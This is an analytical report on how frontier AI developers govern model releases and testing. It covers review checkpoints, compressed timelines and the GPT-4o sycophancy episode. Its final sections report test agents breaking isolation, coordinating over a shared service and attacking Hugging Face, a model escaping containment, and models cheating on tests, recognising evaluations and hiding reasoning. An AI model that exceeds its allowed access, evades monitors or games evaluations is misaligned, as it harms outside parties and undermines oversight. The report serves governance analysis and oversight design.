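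OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. The September announcement describes Astra's safeguards in some detail, but sets no general standard that the next Critical model must meet. Without one, the people who want to launch a model can set the standard after seeing its results.

### Assigning OpenAI's steps to the three lines

The framework does not use the three lines model, so the assignment below is an interpretation.

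| Step | Closest line | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities Report | First line | The framework names no author. Evaluators who work separately from the model's builders would be closer to the second line. |
| Safeguards Report | First line | The people who test the safeguards may be the people who built them. |
| Review and recommendation by the Safety Advisory Group | Second line | Its members are company leaders, and some may run teams whose work they review. |
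| Decision by the chief executive or a designated person | Management, as final owner of the risk | The designated person could be the head of the product under review. |
| Oversight by the board committee | Governing body, outside the three lines | The committee may review a launch but does not have to approve it. |
| Independent check of how OpenAI makes release decisions | Third line | The framework has no such step, although outside auditors check security controls. |

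The Safety Advisory Group is the hardest to assign to one of the three lines. The framework calls it a cross-functional group of OpenAI leaders, while OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls it a team of "internal safety leaders". A cross-functional group might include a research executive reviewing a model that their own staff trained. A safety executive would have a similar conflict of interest if their team built the filters.

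OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and chair of its own advisory group. Members serve one-year terms, and leadership decides whether to reappoint them. Someone who objects to several launches could be off the group within a year, without anyone having to explain why. The chair makes any final decisions for the group, so a minority view might never reach the chief executive. OpenAI does document the group's decision and reasoning. It should also record each member's position on a disputed launch.

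The group also approves the descriptions of possible harm that the thresholds rest on, reviews individual launches, and oversees the company's compliance with the framework. Overseeing compliance resembles third-line work, but the group cannot do it independently because it would be checking its own reviews.

It is also less clear now who compiles the Capabilities Report. The Next Web reported that OpenAI dissolved its preparedness team in July 2026. If the evaluators now work for the research leaders whose models they test, the group's main evidence comes from the first line, and the group needs another way to check it.

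Outsiders may supply part of that check. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. These evaluations can show whether a safeguard works. An internal auditor would also need to find out whether leadership launched a model after the group advised against it, and why.

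Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, reported that the launch of GPT-6.1 in September did not go ahead as planned. An auditor would want to know whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended the decision to pull the release or leadership acted alone, because only a recommendation from the group would be evidence that its review has influence.

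### Release decisions at Google DeepMind and Meta

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a risk of severe harm without further safeguards. Google has revised the framework several times, so a designer should check for a newer version before copying its wording. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of Meta's policy, covers catastrophic risks from cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and loss of control.

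| | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | A corporate governance body reviews the safety case for each critical capability level the model has reached. | The relevant research or product teams review the residual risk, with reviewers from several disciplines "as needed". |
| Who decides | The same governance body decides whether the safety case is adequate. The framework names no single accountable person. | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides. Another passage requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. |
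| What blocks a launch | An inadequate safety case blocks general availability. | A model that would substantially contribute to a catastrophic scenario must wait until Meta has defined, implemented and validated its safeguards. |

Google DeepMind's framework sets the clearer barrier, because a launch cannot proceed until a body has made a positive finding. Its weakness is that a council can approve a launch without any member having to defend the decision later, so a checkpoint based on it should also require a named executive to sign the approval.

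Meta names its decision-makers but leaves their powers unclear. Under one passage, either the Chief AI Officer or the director can approve a deployment, but under another, the director is responsible for deployments and needs the Chief AI Officer's approval. The director also works under the Chief AI Officer and carries out the risk assessments, so neither can act as an independent second-line reviewer. The reviewers from other disciplines could fill that role, but Meta involves them only when it sees a need.

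Meta is also unusual in referring explicitly to a "Lines of Defense" model. It requires a review of new launches across the company to verify beforehand that safeguards are in place. A separate internal governance function periodically reviews risk management and oversees product teams' compliance. The periodic review is close to third-line work, but compliance oversight normally belongs to the second line. Meta would need to separate the two tasks before its board could treat the function's reports as independent assurance.

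All three companies leave the final decision with management or a body inside the company.

### Choosing the form of release

The controls a company keeps over a model depend on how it releases the model. Meta distinguishes five forms of deployment: internal, limited, controlled, closed and open. A controlled deployment goes to a set percentage of a product's users, often to compare two versions. Before such a test, Meta makes a preliminary risk assessment if the model is likely to be more capable in dangerous areas than those it has already deployed. This is sensible because a 1% test of a product with a billion users reaches ten million people.

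When a company releases a model only to selected partners, it knows who has access and can set conditions for each partner. OpenAI used this form of release for GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it rated High. The Next Web reported that access depended on identity checks, account security, monitoring, restrictions on use and legal attestations. It also pointed out that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers capability but not who receives access. The framework lists trusted access as a possible safeguard, but the company still has to decide whom to trust. Someone other than the sales team should approve the list of partners.

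A government can also influence the form a release takes. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported in June that officials had asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026) reported that the White House cleared a public launch about two weeks later, after technical testing. A government's clearance is useful evidence, but it cannot replace the company's own decision, since officials may have examined only the risks that concern them.

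Reviewers who have tested a model only in the developer's own product should not also approve its release through an application programming interface (API). The developer controls the product's interface and tools, but API customers build their own products, and the developer may know little about the people who use them. The same safeguard can also work differently in the two settings. When OpenAI's monitor interrupts Astra in ChatGPT or Codex, it may ask the user to review the action before the task continues, but when it interrupts Astra through the API, the task stops.

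OpenAI combined several forms of release for Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that selected organisations received it first, with paying ChatGPT subscribers and outside developers to follow within days. Only a small group of testers received its most advanced hacking abilities, which limited the riskiest use while most customers got the rest of the model. But a few days leaves very little time to learn from the first group, so a checkpoint should state which findings would delay the wider launch.

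Downloadable weights need the strictest approval because the company cannot recall them and because publishing them removes most of the safeguards. OpenAI's framework lists three main reasons why a malicious user might fail to cause severe harm: the model refuses to help, monitoring catches the user, or only trustworthy people have access. Once anyone can download the weights, the company can no longer monitor use or choose the users. The model may still refuse, but a skilled user can remove the refusals by training it further. The case for release then depends mostly on the model lacking the dangerous ability.

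That case is harder to prove because it has to hold for years. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better tools and methods. A company can respond to a new method by tightening the filters on a model it hosts, but before publishing weights it has to judge what outsiders will achieve over several years. Reviewers should therefore see tests in which experts have retrained the model to remove its refusals, as OpenAI's framework suggests, and should allow a wide margin for later progress.

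A company should also treat publishing the weights of an existing product as a new release. Months of safe use through a hosted service show that the model was safe with its safeguards in place, but this is weak evidence that it would be safe without them. Under the scheme proposed for the three main decisions, the second line must agree to any release. A board committee should also approve any release of weights, even when nobody objects.

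### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI published an account of the episode on 2 May.

Before the launch, the update did well on prepared tests, and a comparison with the old version suggested that the small number of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time.

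OpenAI had favourable numbers for the update and a doubt about it that nobody could measure. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. Over the following weekend it became clear that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions, then on 28 April began returning to the previous version, which took about a day.

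The company overruled a second-line signal from the testers. It didn't say in its account where they worked in the organisation, and some may have worked closely with the model's developers. But they were doing the second line's job by raising doubts about a launch that others wanted. The user results were first-line evidence, the kind a product team collects to learn whether people like a change.

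The user results were also a poor test for sycophancy. People often enjoy agreement and praise, so a model can score better because it has become more sycophantic. OpenAI believed that its training had contributed to the problem in a similar way, by adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If the fault that worries reviewers can itself raise a score, a good score should not count as an answer to their objection.

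OpenAI then changed its launch rules, saying it would formally treat problems with behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch. Qualitative concerns could be enough even when user comparisons looked good. This was an improvement because testers no longer had to quantify their unease for it to count. But OpenAI did not name a person who could block a launch. If the person deciding were also responsible for the product's growth, they could still overrule a similar doubt to meet a launch date.

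The Preparedness Framework would probably not have stopped the update, because it covers only the most severe harms. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had also removed persuasion from the risks the framework tracks, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. The company said it would handle persuasion through usage rules and investigations of misuse. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical commentary, replied that a developer needs to track such risks long before they become problems. The old category might also have missed sycophancy, which is a different fault from deliberate persuasion. The Frontier Governance Framework has since brought "harmful manipulation" back as a risk category, though OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release.

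A developer therefore needs a release checkpoint for ordinary updates as well as for models with dangerous capabilities. The review of an ordinary update can be much lighter than that of a Critical model, as long as a reviewer outside the product team can hold the update while someone investigates a concern.

### Lowering requirements when a rival releases a risky model

The 2025 framework allows OpenAI to adjust the safeguards it requires if another developer creates or releases a model with High or Critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also:

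- assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledge the adjustment;
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

The clause has a reasonable argument behind it. If anyone can already download a model that gives dangerous help, strict filters on OpenAI's model may do little to stop attackers while still obstructing defenders. Adjusting the requirement publicly is also better than quietly interpreting it more loosely.

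The conditions are weaker than they look, however. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of serious attempts at misuse and a rival's stop 50%. OpenAI could lower its figure to 60% and still be more protective than its rival. If every developer had the same clause, each could weaken its safeguards towards those of the least careful company, and the next could then use that lower level as its comparison. Requiring each developer to keep slightly stronger safeguards than the least careful company would slow this decline but not prevent it.

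The condition on overall risk is the main protection, and it depends on a difficult estimate. A second unsafe model can add risk even when the first is already available, because it may be cheaper, easier to use or better at a particular step of an attack. If the rival hosts its model and withdraws it a month later, OpenAI's lower safeguards may then be the weakest on the market. The clause has no expiry date, so a company that copies it should add one and restore the old requirements if the rival fixes or withdraws its model.

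The clause also doesn't assign the decision to anyone outside management. Under the usual procedure, the Safety Advisory Group would advise and leadership would decide, so the executives who feel the competitive pressure would judge whether it justifies weaker safeguards. Anthropic requires explicit approval from both its board and its trust when a similar argument is a major reason for going ahead. OpenAI should have an equivalent requirement, and the second line should confirm the facts about the rival before the board votes.

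Rivals' models can influence an OpenAI release even when OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause. In its ordinary review of safeguards, the Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' deployments. A reviewer could find a weaker safeguard sufficient because a similar model is already available, and OpenAI might never announce an adjustment. The group should therefore record what it would have recommended if no rival had released such a model. If that recommendation is stricter than its actual one, OpenAI should have to meet the clause's conditions before launch.

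## Reviewing under a compressed launch timeline

A company can require evidence, objections and signatures for every release and still give its reviewers only a few days. Reports of this have appeared every year since 2024, mostly about OpenAI.

### Shortened testing from 2024 to 2026

GPT-4o, launched in May 2024, gave OpenAI its first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework. According to a Washington Post report reprinted by the Sun Journal, testers compressed the evaluations into one week despite employees' complaints. Many employees expected the model to pass but were dismayed that the company treated its new procedure as an afterthought. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* adds that OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before testing began.

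Futurism's *We basically failed at the process* reports that OpenAI replied that it "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and acknowledged only that the launch had been stressful. One member of the preparedness team said there had been enough time to finish. But a team member also told the Post that the timing was "squeezed" and the team was "rethinking our whole way of doing it", according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*. These accounts are compatible, because a team can complete every planned test in a week and have no time left to act on a surprising result.

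In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving testers only days to test its models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), which summarizes the report, cites eight people familiar with the matter and says testing had become less thorough. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, GPT-4 had received six months of testing, and one current tester called the change "reckless". Four days after the Financial Times report, OpenAI published an updated framework describing a growing set of automated evaluations that could keep up with more frequent model improvements.

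Outside testers of Anthropic's models have also had little time. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the dates from published documents. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before its launch in September 2025, which Anthropic described as "fairly short notice". It had eight days for Opus 4.5 that November and three working days for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. These figures are better sourced than the anonymous accounts from OpenAI, but they don't show how long Anthropic's own staff spent on testing.

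The most serious case came to light in September 2026. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, describes emails in which two OpenAI employees warned top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees say OpenAI added no security measures. Months later, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face and other organisations. According to The Straits Times (2026), which ran the story under the same headline, OpenAI replied that it was committed to safety and to acting promptly on reported problems. Better monitoring might not have prevented the attack, but the employees had identified a real weakness.

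*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November that staff at both companies feared executives would choose profit over safety. An OpenAI spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and that it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to improve security.

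### How a short timeline weakens each line

The first line gets its evidence too late. If test results arrive the day before launch, the head of product has to write the statement of residual risk while the tests are still running. If a test fails, there is no time to fix the problem and retest, so the company must either miss the date or explain the result away. Explaining it away becomes much more tempting once the company has sent out invitations to a launch party.

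Second-line reviewers may have time to read the evidence but not to question it. Suppose they have three working days to repeat a test of 5,000 attempts, but their connection to the model allows only 1,000 a day. The repeat would take five days, so they must accept either a smaller sample or the product team's original result. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports a similar problem among outside evaluators, who often share a single connection to the model and quickly hit its usage limits.

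The number of reviewers matters as much as the number of days. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI dissolved its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI responded that the team remains. A company could keep such a team and still overload it. If two launches fall in the same fortnight, each gets half the reviewers' attention, even though the schedule gives both the full period.

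The board has the same problem. OpenAI launched Astra two days after rating it Critical, so the board's safety committee had at most two days to examine the final judgement before release.

When the launch timeline is compressed, the third line reports its findings after the launch. That is too late to prevent a bad release, but the findings can still improve the next decision.

### Why a full audit cannot precede every launch

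Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 figure of about 110 days between major releases. They also cite six to eight weeks for a rapid assurance review, a short audit of one urgent issue. The review estimate comes from the Global Fund, which finances health programmes, so an AI developer's reviews could take more or less time.

A review of six to eight weeks would take up 38% to 51% of the 110-day gap and give the company only limited assurance, a lower level of confidence than a full audit provides. Six months of testing, as GPT-4 received, would take more than one and a half times as long as the gap.

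A developer can build its next model while auditors examine the current one, so a review before each launch need not reduce the number of releases. But it would delay each model by six to eight weeks, and by the time customers received it, the next model could be almost halfway to its own launch. Few companies would accept that delay for every release.

Recent gaps have sometimes been shorter. The three Anthropic launches on miclchen's list came 56 and 73 days apart, so an eight-week review would have filled all of the first gap and 77% of the second.

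Second-line review therefore has to happen before the launch, and most audit work alongside or after it. If an eight-week audit starts on launch day, a company with 110 days between launches has 54 days after the audit to correct its process before the next launch. With 56 days between launches it has none, so the auditors should report serious findings as they emerge instead of saving them for a final report.

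### What each remedy costs and how teams can evade it

The simplest protection is a fixed minimum review period, such as five working days for any model that is substantially more capable than the last. It delays the launch even when the model turns out to be harmless. A product team can also use up the period by submitting an unfinished model on the first day and replacing it on the last.

The best-known official review period is a maximum, which protects reviewers much less than a minimum would. In June 2026 a US executive order asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*), so a developer that gave two days would still be within the limit. The arrangement is voluntary and gives officials no power to block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI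 Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*). The White House finalised a testing framework in August but had not published it by mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not establish which models it covered. Outsiders therefore have little way of checking whether a developer allowed enough time.

A minimum review period works much better if the clock starts only when the evidence pack is complete. A delay in testing then pushes back the launch date instead of shortening the review. The downside is that the marketing team can't promise a date until the pack is complete. Teams can also game the rule by putting thin material under every heading, and a hostile reviewer can keep requesting more documents. The company should settle the list of required items before testing begins and give second-line staff one working day to accept the pack or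 name what is missing. If the team changes the model during the review, the clock should restart for every test that the change could affect.

A company can also shorten the review by keeping a standing safety case, so that reviewers examine only what has changed. Staff have to keep the case current even in months without a launch. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. New customers or tools can therefore invalidate the case even if the model's weights stay the same.

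The obvious way to evade a full review is to divide a large change into small ones. Suppose a full review is required when a model's score on a hacking test rises by more than five percentage points. Five successive updates that each add four points would raise the score by 20 points without triggering a review. Reviewers should instead compare each version with the last one that received a full review. The second update would then trigger a review because the score would have risen by eight points.

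Automated tests are expensive to build but save the most time once they exist. Axios reports that the computing cost of larger security tests is becoming prohibitive. A team can also rerun a test until it gets the result it wants. If an unsafe model has a 10% chance of passing a test by luck, it has about a 52% chance of passing at least once in seven attempts. The evidence pack should therefore include every run, and second-line staff should keep some tests that the training team has never seen.

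Reviewers who follow a model from the start of training need less time at the end because they already know its history and have raised their main doubts. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents. Acting in place of a model, the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort, but also found that monitors would have caught the attempts almost immediately if they had been able to read the planning notes. An outsider with three days and access to the finished model could hardly have learned either fact.

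METR has also separated its reviews from launch dates. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during one four-week period. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models at the time. Reviewers on a calendar schedule can take as long as they need, but they may miss a model that appears the week after they finish.

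Embedded reviewers are expensive, and they gradually become colleagues of the people they review. A company can also invite the reviewers to meetings, ignore their advice and later claim that they took part throughout. A reviewer who has not worked on the project should read the final pack, and the embedded reviewer should write their own conclusion for the record.

If the evidence supports some uses but not others, the company can launch to a limited group. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive told staff in June 2026 that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview of GPT-5.6. A limited launch slows sales, and excluded customers may complain that the company is favouring their competitors. The most likely abuse is adding users every day until the "limited" group includes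 nearly everyone, so the approval should name a maximum number of users and require a new decision to exceed it. A limited launch cannot work for downloadable weights, because the first users could pass them on.

All these measures depend on the default outcome when time runs out before a review is finished. If a reviewer's silence counts as agreement, a product team benefits from delivering its evidence late, but if it counts as refusal, the delay hurts that team. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious monitoring alerts follows the same reasoning.

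Refusal by default can hold up a useful product because one reviewer is ill, so every reviewer needs a deputy. It also lets the second line block a launch without explaining why. The company should require a written reason for any refusal and let the head of product appeal to the board committee. Teams may respond to default refusals by declaring every late launch an emergency. A narrow exception for urgent security repairs is reasonable if it covers only the repair and expires within days.

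A company that can adopt just two of these measures should start the review clock only when the evidence is complete and refuse approval by default. Both take little to set up, and together they remove most of the advantage of handing over evidence late.

### A 30-day schedule cut to 10 days

The schedule below is an example for a hosted model that is clearly more capable than its predecessor. It assumes that the company has a standing safety case and that reviewers have followed the training. Days are calendar days.

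| Work | 30-day schedule | 10-day schedule |
|---|---|---|
| First line freezes the model and its safeguards | Day 1 | Day 1 |
| Automated tests | Days 1–4 | Days 1–3 |
| Experts and outside evaluators test the model and attack its safeguards | Days 2–9 | Days 2–5, only where something has changed |
| First line completes the pack and states the residual risk; second line checks that nothing is missing | Day 10 | Day 5 |
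| Second line questions the evidence and repeats selected tests | Days 11–17 | Days 6–8 |
| First line repairs faults and second line checks the new results | Days 18–22 | No time |
| Named executive decides, with second-line agreement | Day 23 | Day 9 |
| Selected customers use the model under close monitoring | Days 24–29 | From day 10 |
| Named executive decides on wide release, with second-line agreement | Day 30 | Not within the 10 days |

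Internal audit has no stage of its own in either version, but it can make one of its unannounced checks the day before the executive decides.

The shorter schedule keeps the frozen version, the automated tests, the completeness check, one round of questions and the power to refuse. It drops slow expert work, such as a laboratory study of whether the model helps people handle a dangerous organism, and, more importantly, the period for repairs. In the 30-day version, a team could spend three days fixing a filter and two days retesting it. In the 10-day version, if reviewers find a serious fault, they have to refuse the launch or set a condition that avoids the fault, such as switching off the affected feature.

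Weekends can reduce the second line's review time much further. If day 1 is a Monday, days 6 to 8 are Saturday, Sunday and Monday, so the second line has one working day. If day 1 is a Thursday, the second line has three, because the weekend falls on days 3 and 4, before the pack is due. The company's rule should therefore set a minimum number of working days for the second line.

If the pack arrives two days late, the 10-day launch timeline should extend to 12 days. Taking the two days from the second line's review would leave it one day to find what the testers missed.

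The missing work can continue while the selected customers use the model, and wide release would still come around day 30. The 10-day schedule gives a small group the model on day 10 instead of day 24, but no one else gets it sooner. That may be worth it for customers who need the model to defend their own systems. An ordinary update with no new dangerous capability could go to all customers after 10 days, as long as reviewers agree that it is ordinary.

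### Whether faster tests can keep quality up

OpenAI's defence of shorter testing is reasonable. In its 2025 update, the company argues that developers can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so evaluations must scale too. It combines automated tests with expert-led "deep dives" that check whether those tests measure the right things. The length of a review is also a poor measure of its quality, because a six-month review may include long waits for people and computers, while an automated system can run thousands of tests overnight and repeat them on every new version.

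This argument is strongest for known dangers that can be tested with clear answers. If a test checks whether a model can exploit a particular software flaw, software can score the result quickly and a human reviewer may add little. Automated tests can also run throughout training, which gives the first line more time to fix a fault before the launch date is close.

Prepared tests are less reliable when nobody knows what to look for. Expert testers sensed a problem with the sycophantic GPT-4o update that the prepared tests had missed. OpenAI also needed new tests and expert-led trials to learn more about Astra's hacking skills.

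Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models have started to cheat more and to learn when someone is evaluating them. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* says that much of what researchers know about deliberate underperformance comes from reading models' written reasoning. But researchers told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide or misreport their reasoning. If a model behaves well only because it recognises the test, running that test a thousand times faster only repeats the misleading result.

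None of this establishes that a longer review would have caught anything the short ones missed. The GPT-4o and o3 reports describe less time and effort, but they don't identify a dangerous capability that extra weeks would have revealed. A company could settle much of the question by continuing the longer review after launch for a random sample of models and counting the serious problems that only the longer review finds. Finding none across several samples would be decent evidence for the shorter schedule, but if the longer review finds even one, the next comparable model should get the 30-day schedule again.

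## Decisions that reach no checkpoint

In July 2026, AI agents in one of OpenAI's internal tests broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI already had detailed rules for releasing models, but its published framework did not require anyone to approve the test before it ran. A developer can design every checkpoint well and still take serious risks through decisions that never reach one.

### How a decision escapes review

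| How it escapes | Example | Why it seems acceptable at the time |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger covers it | A team runs a research test with the filters off, gives an agent a new tool or rewrites its standing instructions. | The policy covers launches, and nobody is launching anything. |
| A team splits it into small changes | Ten updates gradually widen what an agent can do. | Each update is below the threshold. |
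| A team labels it a preview or an experiment | A partner tries an unreleased model on a small share of its users. | The review will come before the "real" launch. |
| It falls between two reports | Staff start using a new model a week after the company finishes a risk report. | The next report will cover it. |
| Someone wrongly believes that it has approval or needs none | A manager hears that the lawyers have cleared a model. | Nobody asks to see the record. |

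A change to a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task, can look too minor to review. After the break-in, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises computer systems during a hacking exercise. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the rate of such compromises could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's production instructions and surrounding software. Removing those instructions and software could therefore raise the risk just as sharply, even if the weights stayed the same.

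Small changes can also add up unintentionally. OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists combinations of seemingly unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, among the common causes of security gaps. Internal systems are especially prone to this because, as Kwon and Casper explain, they have no customers who need a stable version. Because of gaps in the law on internal use, a regulator may not hear of such changes for months.

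Launching a model as an experiment reduces some risks more than others. Releasing it to only 1% of users may prevent most of the harm from misuse, but a model that can break out of its environment can do so in a single run.

### A test outside the release rules

ExploitGym, the test that led to the break-in, measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI runs such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. ExploitGym therefore supplied evidence for a release checkpoint, but no checkpoint applied to running the test itself.

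The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents running on Sol also took part. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said it had left its deployment safeguards off to measure the models' full hacking ability.

OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the safety organisation Redwood Research, describes how about 1,200 agents found a way to message one another through a shared internal service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Agents exploited previously unknown software flaws and used passwords they found online to reach Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July.

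Under the 2025 framework, reviewers had little reason to get involved. Apart from security controls, OpenAI required safeguards during development only at the Critical level, and it had rated Sol High. The research model also had no planned release that would have triggered a review.

A reviewer could have questioned the test itself. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and its creators had warned that some tasks might be impossible. Those 198 tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow, and agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the board. A reviewer could have asked the team to remove the doubtful tasks, limit the agents' working time or give them an acceptable way to give up. Developers already knew that models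 sometimes cheat on tasks they cannot solve, although the need for these changes is easier to see after the incident.

### What the monitoring did not cover

OpenAI did not run its monitors for models' written reasoning on the tests involved in the break-in. At the time, it used those monitors mainly on frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal coding agents.

The purpose of the test is a good reason to switch off filters, because a filter that blocks hacking would hide the ability OpenAI wanted to measure. It is a much weaker reason to leave out monitoring, because a monitor that only alerts staff doesn't stop a model from solving a task. OpenAI could have measured the same ability while watching for activity outside the test.

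OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since agents openly discussed the attack in their reasoning. But OpenAI had made its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so the system would probably do worse against an unfamiliar attack.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not monitored the model because it underestimated what the model could do, The Next Web reported. The decision not to monitor therefore rested on a forecast of the model's ability. A checkpoint would have required someone to write that forecast down and someone else to challenge it. At least two employees had already warned executives about weak monitoring during tests, according to the emails that The New York Times described, so OpenAI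 had people who could have challenged the forecast.

### Who could have stopped the test

OpenAI's August accounts identify several occasions when staff had evidence of a problem.

| Date in 2026 | What staff found | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. | The leaders who handled the July response did not recognise the board's existence or importance. |
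| 27 June | Responders traced suspicious network activity to ExploitGym agents and their message board. | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required. |
| 5–6 July | Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the shared service. | OpenAI rebuilt the service and blocked the routes it knew about. |
| 7 July | OpenAI had those fixes in place. | Cybersecurity tests resumed. |
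| 19 July | A security alert flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI. | Staff began stopping the test about five and a half hours later. |
| 20 July | Investigators connected the activity to Hugging Face. | OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running at all. |

The on-call staff on 27 June knew which test the agents came from and how the agents were communicating. OpenAI reports the staff's advice but not who had the authority to accept or reject it. If the research team had that authority, it was judging whether to interrupt its own work. If the on-call staff had it, they needed a rule that this evidence required a stop, because a busy engineer deciding alone may reasonably treat odd behaviour in a hacking test as part of the test.

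The restart on 7 July was the best opportunity to prevent the break-in. The tests had already stopped, so a longer review would only have delayed their restart. OpenAI's accounts do not identify who approved the restart. A restart checkpoint would have required that person to read every earlier alert about the test and explain why the fixes dealt with the agents' behaviour as well as the particular flaws they had used. The May observation, the June alert and the July compromise would then have been in one evidence pack. The checkpoint might still have failed, because the agents soon found another unknown flaw, but reviewers would have had a strong case for turning on monitoring before the tests resumed.

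Most of the evidence about these decisions comes from OpenAI itself. METR's investigators spent six days on its premises and examined about 1,300 transcripts, almost all from 7 July onward. They did not examine OpenAI's investigation process or planned fixes, which were outside their scope, and they did not verify OpenAI's report. An investigation with this scope can establish a great deal about the agents but cannot explain why managers let the test resume. METR had called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

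OpenAI has since paused some training and promised clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. The rules on stopping and restarting address the failures of June and July most directly, but the August plan does not specify which roles hold each power. Any on-call responder should be able to stop a test alone, because an unnecessary stop wastes some computing time. An unsafe restart can harm people outside the company, so the research lead and a second-line reviewer should both have to agree to it.

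The power to stop a run is also of little use if the controls fail. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that OpenAI's kill switch failed during the 20 September escape.

### The Deployment Safety Board episodes

Before ChatGPT became popular, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board responsible for reviewing new models for serious risks before public release. In three reported episodes from 2022 and 2023, models or features may have bypassed the board.

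Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the first public account of the Indian test in a June 2024 New York Times article by Kevin Roose. He said that in 2022 Microsoft had tested a version of its Bing search engine containing an unreleased version of GPT-4 in India without the board's approval. Microsoft initially denied that the test used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, it acknowledged that it had run small tests with an early version of GPT-4 before the board had reviewed them, but said the board approved them later.

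Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in March 2025 that nobody had told OpenAI's directors that Microsoft had skipped the approval. One director learned of it from an employee in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting.

Hagey also described two disputes about approvals inside OpenAI. In late 2022 the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told directors that the Deployment Safety Board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for evidence and found that the safety board had approved only one. In 2023 Altman reportedly told Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, that OpenAI's legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need the safety board's review. When Murati checked, the company's top lawyer denied saying this.

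These are journalists' accounts of private conversations, and they don't establish whether Altman misled anyone or misunderstood what the board and the lawyers had decided. In March 2024, OpenAI said an outside law firm had attributed Altman's brief removal in November 2023 to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety. That finding doesn't show what the Deployment Safety Board had approved.

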